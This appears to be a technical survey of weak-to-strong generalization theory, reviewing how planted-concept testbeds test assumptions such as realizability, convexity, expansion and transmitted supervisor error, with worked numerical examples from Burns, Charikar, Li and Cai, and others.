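# Controlled testbeds with planted concepts for checking the assumptions of weak-to-strong theory

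## What weak-to-strong theory assumes about supervisor, student and task

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model, trained only on the labels of a less capable model, becomes more accurate than the model that labelled its data. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wanted a stand-in for a problem that nobody could study directly. People may one day have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot reliably judge, and some of their labels will then be wrong. A small model that supervises a large one is in a similar position, but the experimenter has the right answers and can count the mistakes.

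Theorists have worked out conditions under which the student should outperform its supervisor. These conditions involve the true answer for every possible input, the supervisor's exact mistakes and the student's internal features, but ordinary datasets provide little of this information. Researchers therefore check the conditions in controlled testbeds, which are settings where they choose some of these things themselves. A planted concept is a true labelling function that the experimenter chose.

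### The basic experiment

Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, the weak supervisor, on true labels for a task. (Fine-tuning is further training, on a narrower task, of a model that has already learned from a large body of text.) The supervisor then labelled fresh examples. These labels, which can be wrong, are called pseudolabels. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on the pseudolabels alone. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on true labels, and that version's performance is the strong ceiling.

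The gain is the supervisor's error minus the student's error, both measured against the truth, so it is positive when the student has the lower error. The performance gap recovered is the student's improvement over the supervisor divided by the strong ceiling's improvement over the supervisor. If the supervisor gets 60 percent of test questions right, the student 70 and the strong ceiling 80, the gain is 10 percentage points and the performance gap recovered is one half.

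Burns and colleagues found that students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, but by widely varying margins. On standard language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40 percent when the two models were closer in size. In reward modelling, where a model predicts which of several chatbot answers a person would prefer, students usually recovered about 10 percent.

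It is odd that students outperform their supervisors. Training pushes the student to reproduce the supervisor's pseudolabels, including the mistakes, and with unlimited data a student that simply fits them should match the supervisor exactly and gain nothing over it. Something must prevent the student from learning the mistakes while still letting it learn what the supervisor gets right. Theorists disagree about what does this, and each explanation has its own assumptions.

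### Five families of assumption

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, make two assumptions about what the student can express. They study regression, where the model predicts a number and is scored by squared error. The student has a fixed representation, the features it computes from an input, and learns only a final predictor on top. The first assumption, realizability, is that some predictor available to the student equals the true concept. The second, convexity, is that any weighted average of two available predictors is also available, which holds for the linear final layer that practitioners commonly train. Under both assumptions, the gain is at least as large as the misfit, the disagreement between the trained student and its pseudolabels.

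Misfit is easy to measure, but the distance between the true concept and the closest predictor the student could express is not. Realizability assumes this distance is zero. When it is ε, Charikar and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee with an extra error term of order √ε. On natural data with true labels available, the remaining error of a student trained on those labels gives a rough estimate of the distance, but that error also includes label noise and the effects of imperfect training.

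In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) study students that can express exactly the functions in some fixed linear space. Unlabelled data determine the gain if the concept lies in that space, but not if it may lie outside. For the second case, they construct two worlds with the same inputs, pseudolabels and trained students, in which the same supervisor has a gain of −1 in the first and 3 in the second. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two worlds, although a modest number of true labels may.

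*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives a different answer for classification, based on which examples are neighbours. Two texts might count as neighbours if one paraphrases the other. The answer relies on expansion and robustness. Expansion means, roughly, that groups of wrongly labelled or unlabelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours. Robustness means that the student gives most examples the same label as most of their neighbours. A robust student cannot easily copy a mistake, because it would then also get correctly labelled neighbours wrong, and training penalises that.

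Checking expansion requires the true labels, to separate good pseudolabels from bad, and a way to produce neighbours. It also requires finding the worst case over very many groups of examples, a problem that is coNP-complete, so no efficient exact method is known. Lang and colleagues instead estimated expansion on film reviews. Their supervisor was a rule that counted the words "incredible" and "horrible", language models wrote the neighbours, and a random search looked for groups that expanded badly. They estimated expansion at 0.848 for negative reviews and 0.497 for positive ones. On the negative reviews that the rule covered, the rule was wrong 11 percent of the time and the student at most 4 percent over five runs. On the positive ones, the rule was wrong 33 percent of the time and the student 35 percent in its worst run. The pattern fits the theory, but two labels on one dataset are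 weak evidence. The estimate is also imprecise, because a random search can miss the worst group and so overstate expansion, while an imperfect supply of neighbours can understate it.

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, propose a simpler, related quantity called overlap density. It is the share of examples that contain both an easy feature the supervisor can use and a hard feature only the student can use. The supervisor uses the easy feature to label these examples correctly, and the student learns the hard feature from them. In real data the overlapping examples are not marked, so Shin and colleagues infer which ones they are from the supervisor's confidence and from similarities between examples.

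Another family of assumptions holds that the student outperforms its supervisor because it has trouble copying the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did, and a first experiment of theirs with constructed errors also linked harder copying to larger gains. The important quantity is the transmitted error, the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent and therefore inherits. It can differ widely between supervisors of equal quality. In an example from Li and Cai, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student can represent the large component of the supervisors' error.

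Applying the theory requires splitting the supervisor's error into the part transmitted to the student and the part filtered out. A labelled test set gives only the overall error rate. The split requires both true labels and a description of what the student can represent. Such a description exists for a linear predictor on fixed features, but it is much harder to obtain for a language model whose every weight can change in fine-tuning. The source of the errors may also matter. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may represent human behaviour very well, which could make human errors easier for them to copy than small models' errors are for today's students.

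The student may also outperform the supervisor when both models are good enough for the task but rely on different features. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of identifying a car's brand from a photograph. Suppose the supervisor uses the car's shape and the student uses the logo. If the supervisor has learned errors from noisy training labels, those errors depend on shape. For the student, they act like random noise, which averages out over many pseudolabels. Where the two sets of features overlap, the student inherits the error. The correlation dimension measures this overlap. It is zero when the two feature spaces have nothing in common and is at most the dimension of the smaller one.

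Natural data are more informative here than elsewhere, because comparing two representations requires inputs and models but no task labels. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, built a related label-free measure and found that it predicted trends in student performance in experiments with 52 large language models. However, Dong and colleagues also assume that both representations capture the concept almost completely, with approximation errors well below the level of label noise, and checking this requires labels.

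Finally, a student may be able to express the concept and still never find it. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a model in which the true answer depends on the input through a single hidden direction. The student searches for that direction in small steps from a starting direction set by pre-training, and succeeds only if it starts close enough. Checking whether it does requires knowing the angle between the starting direction and the hidden one, but in a real language model nobody knows the hidden direction, or whether there is just one.

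Yao and colleagues used a substitute for the angle in the theorem. They measured how well a simple linear classifier could predict the right answer from the features of saved pre-training checkpoints of two open language models, Pythia and OLMo. In one setting, this score accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in student performance. It is a useful correlate, but computing it requires true labels. Today's models may also have an unusually good start. Burns and colleagues note that the models' training text already contains many examples of human-level performance on the tasks in question, but there may be no such examples for superhuman abilities.

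### What a testbed can plant

An experimenter can set the concept, the supervisor's error and the student's representation by construction. The concept is a function that the experimenter wrote down or drew at random and can evaluate at any input. The experimenter can impose the supervisor's error directly, for instance with a rule that fails on a chosen kind of input, instead of relying on a trained model's mistakes. The student's representation can contain the concept, miss it by a known distance, or share a known number of features with the supervisor's.

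A testbed need not plant all three. Once the concept is planted, the experimenter can compute an ordinary trained supervisor's errors exactly at any input, even without having chosen them. Knowing the concept is also useful for more than scoring errors. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) splits the concept into components and shows that, in some regimes, there is a gain if and only if the energy in a certain band of components is negligible compared with the supervisor's error. An experimenter who plants the concept knows the coefficients of these components, whereas nobody can list them for a natural task such as judging the sentiment of a review.

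Experiments range from fully synthetic to natural. At the synthetic end, Charikar and colleagues drew Gaussian inputs, passed them through a randomly initialised network to get the true representation, and drew the tasks at random too. In a semi-synthetic setup, the experimenter plants some parts and takes the rest from the real world. The film-review study is semi-synthetic because its supervisor is a two-word rule, while the texts, the sentiment labels and the student's features are natural. Experiments that feed constructed errors to a pretrained language model are also semi-synthetic. The main experiments of Burns and colleagues are at the natural end, since the supervisor's mistakes are whatever a small model gets wrong and a benchmark's labels stand in for the concept. Each step towards natural data makes the setup more like the systems people care about, but leaves the experimenter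 with one fewer quantity they can compute.

### Three uses of a testbed

The most modest use of a planted testbed is to check a theorem's prediction at finite size. Many weak-to-strong results hold only in the limit of unlimited data or dimension, or are inequalities with unspecified constants. Charikar and colleagues prove that the gain is at least the misfit, up to error terms that shrink as one over the fourth root of the number of pseudolabels. They used 2,000 pseudolabels per task, which makes that factor about 0.15 before any constants, so the guarantee could be quite loose. Although the theorem gives only a lower bound, the gain was almost equal to the misfit across 100 planted tasks.

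A testbed can also show what happens when an assumption fails. Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles in the same simulation, making the network with the better representation the supervisor and the one with the worse representation the student. Misfit then measured how much accuracy the student had lost. Because misfit is calculated the same way in both cases, a large value on natural data can mean a large gain or a large loss, depending on which model has the better representation, which can't be determined from misfit alone.

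The remaining use is to disprove a claim that some condition is necessary, which takes only one counterexample. Many explanations give the student an advantage over the supervisor, such as greater capacity, stronger regularization (a penalty that keeps the fitted function simple) or training that stops early. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, removed all of these. Their supervisor and student are linear regressions of the same form, fitted by the same rule, with no penalty and no early stopping. The student still outperforms the supervisor when the number of pseudolabels is in an intermediate range, because with too few it learns too little of the concept and with too many it fits the supervisor's noise. None of these advantages is therefore necessary. Xue and colleagues use a toy example to show that a student can also overfit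 the supervisor's mistakes on its training data and still do better on new inputs. Failure to fit those mistakes, which explains the gain in the expansion theory, is therefore only one of the ways a gain can arise.

Yao and colleagues call pre-training an essential prerequisite for weak-to-strong generalization. They also list theoretical models, including random feature networks, in which students beat their supervisors without pre-training. Those models refute the claim if it covers every learner, but Yao and colleagues say they mean only large language models, so a random feature network has no bearing on it. A counterexample would have to be a language model that starts from random weights and still beats its supervisor.

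## Planting the true concept and the student's representation

Charikar and colleagues built their simulation to test one prediction, that a student's gain is at least its misfit. Two later papers reused the design with other measures of error: *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025; distinct from the 2026 paper on pre-training) and *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025). In all three testbeds, the experimenter plants the true concept and controls how well the student's features suit it. The supervisor's errors are a by-product of its worse features.

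### Building the testbed

A neural network with random weights, which is never trained, turns each input, a list of 8 random numbers, into 16 features. This network defines the true representation. Each task is a weighted sum of the features with randomly drawn weights, so drawing new weights for the sum gives a new task that depends on the same features.

Charikar and colleagues created separate representations for the supervisor and the student in two ways. In the first, they drew ten tasks, labelled 2,000 inputs for each, and trained a 2-layer supervisor network and an 8-layer student network on all ten. They fixed the final weights for each task at their true values, so the networks only had to learn the features. In the second, they made two copies of the true network and added independent random noise to every weight, with more noise in the supervisor's copy. They also ran a version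 in which the student has the true network, which guarantees realizability.

They then froze both representations and drew 100 new tasks. For each task, the supervisor fitted its weighted sum to 2,000 true labels and labelled 2,000 fresh inputs. The student fitted its weighted sum to those pseudolabels. They estimated the supervisor's error, the student's error and the misfit on another 2,000 inputs, then plotted gain against misfit, with one point per task.

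| Setting | Charikar and colleagues | Yao and colleagues | Mulgund and Pabbaraju |
|---|---|---|---|
| True network | 5 layers | 16 layers | 5 hidden layers |
| Measure of error | squared error | divergence between normalised outputs | cross-entropy, 2 to 100 classes |
| Pre-training tasks | 10 | 20 (appendix: 10) | 10 |
| Noise in supervisor's weights (standard deviation) | 0.05 | 3 | no perturbed version |
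| Noise in student's weights (standard deviation) | 0.01 | 0.1 | no perturbed version |
| Student's final predictor | weighted sum | weighted sum | mix of 100 logistic predictors |

Yao and colleagues' main text and appendix give different numbers of pre-training tasks, and the difference could matter. Ten tasks test only ten combinations of the 16 features. A network can get all ten right and still be wrong in the six remaining directions, and new tasks will generally depend on those too. Twenty tasks are enough to determine all 16.

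The depth of the true network also matters. An 8-layer network can copy a 5-layer one of the same width exactly, by passing signals unchanged through the spare layers. So in the original design, the trained student's features are imperfect only because its training is imperfect. Yao and colleagues' student could miss part of the concept even after unlimited training, because an 8-layer network generally can't copy a 16-layer one.

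### What is exact and what is approximate

The experimenter can evaluate the concept, the supervisor and the student at any input, and so can compute the error at each input exactly. The average errors are estimates from 2,000 random inputs, and drawing more inputs makes them as precise as needed.

Realizability is certain only when the student has the true network. In the other versions, the experimenter doesn't set the distance between the concept and the student's best predictor but can measure it with plenty of noise-free true labels. Neither Charikar and colleagues nor Yao and colleagues report this distance for their synthetic runs, so readers can't compare the scatter in the plots with the error term the theory allows.

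Convexity holds for weighted sums but fails for logistic predictors, which turn a weighted sum into a probability, because the average of two logistic curves is not a logistic curve.

The basic theorem also assumes that the student finds the best possible fit to the supervisor. Charikar and colleagues only approximated this fit, using gradient descent with 1,000 passes through the data. They could have computed it exactly, since with squared error a formula gives the best weights. Having only 2,000 pseudolabels probably matters little here, because the student fits only about 16 weights to them.

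All the points in a plot share one true network and one pair of representations, so the 100 tasks are not independent tests of the theory. Charikar and colleagues also used the same random seed in all their synthetic experiments. Their plots show that the relation holds across tasks, but not how much it would change with a different random network.

### How closely gain tracked misfit

Charikar and colleagues found that gain and misfit were nearly equal in all three versions of the experiment, with the true network, with trained representations and with perturbed ones. Yao and colleagues ran the same three versions, and their points also cluster around the line where gain equals misfit. Neither paper gives a correlation or a fitted slope, so the evidence is visual.

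Geometry explains why gain and misfit came out nearly equal. The concept, the supervisor and the trained student can be treated as three points, with squared error as squared distance. The student's available predictors form a convex set, and training picks the point in that set closest to the supervisor. If the concept is also in the set, the angle at the student is at least 90 degrees, so the squared distance from the supervisor to the concept is at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which is the theorem. Unrestricted weighted sums form a flat set, where the angle is exactly 90 degrees, so Pythagoras's theorem makes gain and misfit equal regardless of the supervisor's errors. Under squared error, the plot for the student with the true network therefore had to show near-equality, so it mainly confirms that training came close to the best fit.

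The other two versions are more informative because the concept may lie outside the student's set. An identity in Li and Cai implies that misfit minus gain then equals twice the average product of the concept and the part of the pseudolabels that the student leaves unfitted, which can be positive or negative. In their two-world example, the misfit is 1 in both worlds, but one has a loss and the other a gain.

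Gain and misfit differ by at most 2√(ε × misfit), where ε is the squared distance between the concept and the student's best predictor. If ε is 1 percent of the misfit, the two can differ by up to 20 percent of the misfit. Points close to the line therefore mean either that ε was small or that the part of the concept the student missed was almost unrelated to the part of the pseudolabels it left unfitted. The plots don't show which explanation is correct, although the testbed contains everything needed to find out.

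### When realizability or convexity fails

The same identity explains why misfit measured a loss when Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models' roles. A nearly perfect supervisor's labels almost match the concept, so what the student fails to fit is the part of the concept it can't express. The gain is therefore about minus the misfit.

Reducing the pre-training data can also reverse the weak and strong roles. Charikar and colleagues cut pre-training from ten tasks with 2,000 inputs each to five tasks with 250 inputs each, and changed nothing else. The 8-layer network then learned worse features than the 2-layer one, and misfit again measured a loss rather than a gain. They conclude that the quality of a model's representation, and not just its expressive power, should decide which model counts as strong.

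On natural data, Charikar and colleagues' results fit the simple theorem less closely than their summary suggests. They trained students to predict properties of molecules and reported each supervisor's error minus the misfit. If the theorem applies, this difference is an upper limit on the student's error. On the Lipop dataset, all eight students exceeded the limit, so misfit overstated the gain, by 0.04 to 0.17 on student errors of 1.07 to 1.24. On the ESOL dataset, misfit overstated the gain by 1.1 to 3.4, and for four of the eight supervisors the limit was negative, which is impossible for a squared error. Charikar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's error terms are not negligible there. With natural labels, it is hard to tell how much of the discrepancy comes from a concept outside the student's class and how much from having too few examples.

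They also deliberately broke convexity by passing the final weighted sum through a fixed curve (tanh, ReLU or sigmoid). The theorem no longer applied, but the gain still tracked the misfit with all three curves. The relation can evidently hold without convexity, although three curves on one random network don't show how generally it does.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, later proved a version that requires neither convexity nor realizability. Their result concerns averages over many randomly trained supervisors and students and includes an explicit leftover term. For squared error, this term is proportional to the student's typical error multiplied by its typical distance from the average of all the supervisors that could have led to that student. If that distance is zero, the average gain is at least the average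 misfit. In an example based on ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights), they prove that the leftover term vanishes as the student grows while the misfit stays positive.

In practice, researchers usually can't compute that average supervisor, but an experimenter with a planted concept could approximate it by training many supervisors on fresh samples. The existing plots aren't a test of this version of the theorem, because the theorem is about variation between training runs and the plots show only one draw of the representations.

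### From squared error to classification

Most weak-to-strong experiments involve classification, where models output probabilities and training minimises cross-entropy, a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. Mulgund and Pabbaraju extend the geometric argument to this case with Bregman divergences. A Bregman divergence is the height of a convex curve at one point above the tangent drawn at another. Depending on the curve, it can be squared distance or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and differs from cross-entropy only by an amount that the model can't change. The inequality behind the right-angle argument holds for all Bregman divergences, so the gain in cross-entropy is at least the misfit, measured as a KL divergence.

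One complication is that KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, and the proof needs the opposite order from ordinary training. Ordinary training mainly penalises a student for giving low probability to answers where the supervisor gives high probability, whereas the reversed version mainly penalises it for giving high probability where the supervisor gives low. Another complication is that logistic predictors don't form a convex set, so Mulgund and Pabbaraju train a weighted mix of k logistic predictors. The set of such mixes gets closer to convex as k grows, and with c classes the remaining error term is of order √(c/k).

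Their synthetic runs used trained representations and k = 100, with 2, 10, 50 and 100 classes. Gain and misfit were again roughly equal, but the points were noisier with 100 classes. They attribute the noise to the error term. Consistent with this, √(c/k) rises from 0.14 with two classes to 1 with 100. Overfitting is another possible cause, because with 100 classes the mix has about 158,000 adjustable weights for 2,000 pseudolabelled inputs, compared with about 1,700 weights for two classes.

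Changing k would help separate these explanations, because a larger k should shrink the error term but worsen overfitting. Mulgund and Pabbaraju varied k only on natural datasets, where the difference between misfit and gain shrank as k rose from 1 to 100, except on ImageNet, an image dataset with 1,000 classes. That favours their explanation, but a synthetic test would be cleaner.

On natural text and image data, misfit was consistently larger than gain. Students trained on true labels still had a substantial loss, so realizability, the assumption that the student can represent the true concept, had failed. Mulgund and Pabbaraju then scored the models against the predictions of the best student trained on true labels (the strong ceiling) instead of the true labels themselves. The student can represent this planted concept, and the points moved much closer to the line where gain equals misfit.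 Failed realizability was therefore probably a major cause of the discrepancy. But gain in the new plot measures progress towards the strong ceiling's answers, which may be wrong.

Yao and colleagues use KL divergence differently. They rescale each model's outputs to sum to one over all inputs, then compare two models as if each were a probability distribution over inputs. A student whose outputs are all twice too large therefore counts as perfect, whereas ordinary regression would penalize it. Their proof also uses the reversed order. The ordinary order requires an extra condition on the concept, the supervisor and the student, but the synthetic points lay around the same line for both orders.

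### Calibration and overfitting

Yao and colleagues also study whether a student inherits its supervisor's calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, for example if it is right about 80 percent of the time when it is 80 percent confident. They prove that a student's calibration error is close to its supervisor's when the two models' predictions are close. With two classes, the calibration errors differ by at most √(1 − e^(−d)), where d is the KL divergence between the models. A similar bound applies to the loss.

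Both bounds are loose. A divergence of 0.01 allows the calibration error to change by 0.10, about twice the calibration error of the smallest models in the experiments (0.042 and 0.049). The bound on the loss includes a constant of about 650 if the lowest probability in use is 1 percent, so it is informative only when the models agree almost completely.

The tests of these ideas used GPT-2 and Pythia language models rather than planted concepts. As students trained for more epochs, or passes through the pseudolabels, they became less accurate and their calibration error fell towards the supervisor's. The largest GPT-2 student ended up less accurate than its supervisor.

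The synthetic regression testbed is poorly suited to studying this kind of overfitting, because a student with frozen features and about 16 adjustable weights can't memorise 2,000 pseudolabels. An experimenter would have to unfreeze the features or add many more. Mulgund and Pabbaraju's version would be good for checking the calibration bound, since the true probability of every class is known at every input.

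### Trained and perturbed representations

Perturbation and shallow training both give the supervisor worse features, but they cause different kinds of error. Perturbation adds independent noise to each weight, so it damages all the features without favouring any pattern. The noise in the supervisor's copy is also unrelated to the noise in the student's. The resulting errors are still a fixed function of the input, unlike random label flips, but they have no built-in connection to which inputs are hard for the student.

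Training produces more structured errors. A 2-layer network learns the parts of the concept that a shallow network can fit and misses the rest. The student and supervisor also learn from the same pre-training tasks, so they can make the same errors. With only ten tasks, for example, both may be wrong in the same six directions.

The relation between gain and misfit doesn't seem to depend on the kind of representation. The theory places no conditions on the supervisor's errors, and the plots look alike for both kinds. For classification, the evidence covers only trained representations.

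The size of the student's gain probably depends on the type of error the supervisor makes. A student inherits the errors it can express, so it should gain less from a supervisor that shares its blind spots than from an equally inaccurate one whose errors are unrelated to its features. Charikar and colleagues argue that the type of disagreement doesn't matter in their setting, because under realizability any misfit moves the student towards the truth. They are right about the value of a given amount of misfit, but the type of error affects how much misfit there is. Neither they nor Yao and colleagues tested the effect of error type by comparing trained and perturbed supervisors with equal error.

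Comparing perturbed supervisors across the two papers wouldn't settle the question either, because the noise levels are so different. Under common initialisations, the weights in a layer with 16 inputs have a typical size of roughly 0.1 to 0.4. Noise of 0.05 damages such a network, but noise of 3 practically replaces it with a new random one.

The choice also affects conclusions about which model is stronger. With perturbation, the experimenter decides this by setting the noise levels. The reversal with scarce pre-training data could appear only with training, because there the stronger model is determined by the outcome of the experiment.

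Trained representations are the better guide to language models because small and large models often learn from similar text and may make similar mistakes. They resemble language models only partly, since the testbed networks learn from a handful of tasks whose final weights are already correct. With either method, the experimenter can control how accurate the supervisor is, but not which inputs it gets wrong.

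## Planting the supervisor's errors

Two supervisors can be wrong equally often and still teach a student very different things. *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* (Drory, Avidan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an annotator who sorts photographs of cats and dogs and calls every poodle a cat. Another annotator might make as many mistakes at random. A student trained on the random mistakes still sees every breed labelled correctly most of the time, while one trained on the poodle mistakes never sees a poodle labelled as a dog. Because an error rate is an average over all inputs, it doesn't show which inputs are mislabelled or whether the student's features can distinguish them from the rest.

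To vary the pattern of errors at a fixed rate, an experimenter can start from true labels, score every example, and flip the labels of the highest-scoring examples until the error rate reaches a target. Burns and colleagues similarly built five sets of labels, each with the same error rate as a real weak supervisor. They flipped labels at random, on the longest prompts, on the shortest prompts, on the examples where the strong ceiling was least confident, and on those where it was most confidently right. The share of the performance gap recovered varied widely between the sets. Students trained on the real supervisor's labels often improved at first and then began to learn the mistakes. This happened much faster when the errors were on the longest prompts, while students trained on labels with random errors often kept improving throughout.

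### Copyable and random errors

A simpler experiment in the same paper isolates how easily the student can copy the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues took SciQ, a set of science questions that they had turned into a two-way classification task, and ran it through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family to get a list of features for each question. They then defined a family of limited models M_k, each a logistic regression given only the first k features. A student given all the features can copy any M_k exactly by assigning zero weight to the rest.

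Burns and colleagues trained the supervisors on 10,000 questions with true labels and used them to label another 13,000. They then trained the students, also logistic regressions, on those pseudolabels. On test questions, they measured each student's accuracy and how often it agreed with its supervisor.

When the errors were copyable, the students barely improved on their supervisors, and they agreed with the supervisors much more often than the supervisors were right. In a task with two possible answers, that happens only if more than half of the student's mistakes are ones the supervisor also made. Agreement still fell short of 100 percent, probably because the students had limited data and a light penalty on large weights.

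For comparison, they flipped true labels at random until the labels were as accurate as those of the M_k supervisors. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels. Agreement between student and labels means something different here than it does with the M_k supervisors. If the labels are right 70 percent of the time and the student 90 percent, with unrelated mistakes, the two agree on only 66 percent of questions.

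They also mixed the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of M_300's labels. A student with all the features came close to M_300's accuracy. If M_300 were right 80 percent of the time and the experimenter flipped a random fifth of its labels, 68 percent of the labels would be correct. The student would reach about 80 percent but no higher, because it removes the random errors and keeps the copyable ones.

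Drory and colleagues showed in 2018 that the pattern of label errors matters as well as their number. This experiment applied the idea to weak-to-strong generalization, but it is weak evidence about language models because it uses only one dataset and one model's features. Its copyable errors are also an extreme case, since a real small model computes features of its own that a larger model may not share. Finally, logistic regression has no bias toward the true rule when a false one fits the labels better, whereas pre-training might give a language model such a bias.

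Burns and colleagues tried an extreme case with fine-tuned language models. They added a sentence to every prompt that gave the supervisor's answer, so the student could imitate the supervisor by reading it. The average performance gap recovered fell to 0.002, from about 0.2 on the unmodified tasks. With an extra training term that rewards confident predictions, even ones that contradict the supervisor, the average fell from about 0.8 to 0.046. Pre-training evidently doesn't prevent a student from imitating its supervisor when copying is this easy.

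### What later work established

Later theory explains more precisely which errors a student copies. Xue and colleagues study students with fixed features and focus on the principal ones, roughly those that can be estimated reliably from the available data. They prove that the supervisor's errors keep the student below its strong ceiling only in directions that the student's principal features cover and the supervisor's do not. A student can overfit other errors in training without repeating them on new inputs, so experimenters should measure copying on held-out inputs, as Burns and colleagues did.

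*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) studied 12 pairs of ordinary language models on 15 tasks. It measured how similar the supervisor's and student's mistakes were before weak-to-strong training, adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. The less similar the mistakes, the more the student improved during training, with a correlation of −0.85. Controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models shrank the correlation to −0.35, so much of the relation reflects differences in accuracy. The paper also measures improvement from the student's own starting accuracy, whereas the gain compares the student with the supervisor.

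Goel and colleagues note that they can't establish causation without a way to make a model less similar to another while leaving its capabilities intact. Planted errors come close to this, because the experimenter can keep the student and the error rate fixed and change only how the errors relate to the student's features.

### Transmitted error

Li and Cai turn copyability into an exact quantity for a student that fits its pseudolabels by least squares, using any function in a fixed linear space. They split the supervisor's error into a transmitted part, which lies in the student's space, and a filtered part at right angles to it. Call their average squares T and F. Let A be the squared distance from the concept to the student's space, which is the error the student would have with unlimited true labels. With unlimited pseudolabels,

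- the supervisor's error is T + F,
- the student's error is A + T,
- the gain is F − A.

The student removes the filtered error, F, but adds an error, A, from the part of the concept that it can't express. It outperforms the supervisor only if F is larger than A.

Their main example has just two directions, one inside the student's space and one outside, and A = 2. There are two worlds with two supervisors each:

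| World | Supervisor's error | Where that error lies | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 8 | outside the student's space | 2 | 6 |
| Filtering | 2 | inside the student's space | 4 | −2 |
| Copying | 8 | inside the student's space | 10 | −2 |
| Copying | 2 | outside the student's space | 2 | 0 |

The supervisors have the same average error, 5, and the same error spectrum (the average squared errors along separate directions), 4 and 1, in both worlds. But the students' average error is 3 in the filtering world and 6 in the copying world. In the filtering world, the less accurate supervisor produces the better student.

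The sizes of all the supervisors' errors and the correlations between them don't necessarily determine the student's error. Li and Cai prove that, given enough dimensions inside and outside the student's space, these quantities are compatible with any student error from A to A plus the supervisor's whole error. The student's error also depends on how the supervisors' errors align with the student's features.

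The simple split holds for every concept and every error only if the student fits by ordinary least squares. A penalty on large weights shrinks predictions, and a supervisor that exaggerates can cancel the shrinkage. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the true value is 1 and the student predicts half of whatever label it is trained on. It therefore predicts 0.5 when trained on true labels, but 1 when trained by a supervisor that answers 2. To test transmitted error cleanly, an experimenter should leave the penalty out or track its effect.

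### Why weighting by accuracy can fail

Averaging several supervisors' labels to make them as accurate as possible does not necessarily produce the best student. A natural approach is to give more accurate supervisors more weight. If their errors are uncorrelated, weights inversely proportional to their squared errors give the most accurate average.

Li and Cai prove this by construction, and a numerical example shows the effect. Suppose a noisy supervisor has a transmitted error of 0.01 and a filtered error of 100, while a careful one has a transmitted error of 1 and a filtered error of 0.01. Weighting by accuracy gives the careful supervisor 99 percent of the weight, and the student inherits an error of 0.98. The best weights for the student put 99 percent on the noisy supervisor, which reduces the inherited error to about 0.01. These weights raise the error in the averaged labels from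 1 to 98, but the student filters out nearly all of it.

More extreme numbers can make the ratio between the two inherited errors arbitrarily large. But the comparison leaves out A, and if A is large, the choice of weighting may make little difference to the student's total error. The comparison also assumes unlimited pseudolabels. With a finite number, some of the filtered error gets through by chance, roughly in proportion to the number of the student's adjustable weights divided by the number of pseudolabels. If the filtered error behaves like independent noise, a student with 16 weights and 2,000 pseudolabels (about the size of Charikar and colleagues' testbed) would pick up an error of about 0.78 from the noisy supervisor. Its total inherited error would be 0.79, only slightly better than the 0.98 from weighting by accuracy.

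Picking the supervisor with the largest gain doesn't solve the problem, because a large gain can simply mean that the supervisor was bad. Suppose the student can express the concept, so A is zero. A supervisor with an error of 21, of which 10 is transmitted, gives a gain of 11. One with an error of 1.01, of which 0.01 is transmitted, gives a gain of only 1 but a far better student.

### Li and Cai's simulations

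Li and Cai test their results in four synthetic modules, which cover the value of supervisors, what unlabelled data can reveal, how many true labels each decision needs, and what changes with limited data. The first two modules draw random concepts, errors or other settings and then compute the average errors exactly. The other two also simulate samples of data, because they measure the effects of sampling.

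Li and Cai's experiment most relevant to planted errors compares supervisors' accuracy with how good their students turn out to be. Each simulated group has ten supervisors, with errors between 0.5 and 2 in a space of 60 dimensions, 15 of which the student can represent. In one condition the errors point in random directions, so the student inherits about a quarter of each. In the other, they draw the inherited share from a distribution that favours values near zero and one. Over 2,000 groups per condition, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 with random directions and 0.34 with the uneven shares.

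Accuracy is a good guide only when students inherit a similar share of every supervisor's error. Li and Cai chose the shares, so 0.34 isn't an estimate of how misleading accuracy is in practice. They leave that question to future work, and all their experiments are synthetic.

The module on true labels measures how many labels are needed to tell which gains are positive, with at most a 10 percent chance of getting any of them wrong. When all the gains depended on the same unknown quantity, 100 to 110 labels were enough, whether there were 2 gains or 256. When each gain depended on a separate quantity, the number rose from 175 to 749. The module on limited data shows that rare inputs can also increase the error. In two designs with the same spectrum, choosing the weights with only 64 unlabelled inputs added 0.063 to the error when the inputs were well spread and 0.648 when important ones were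 rare.

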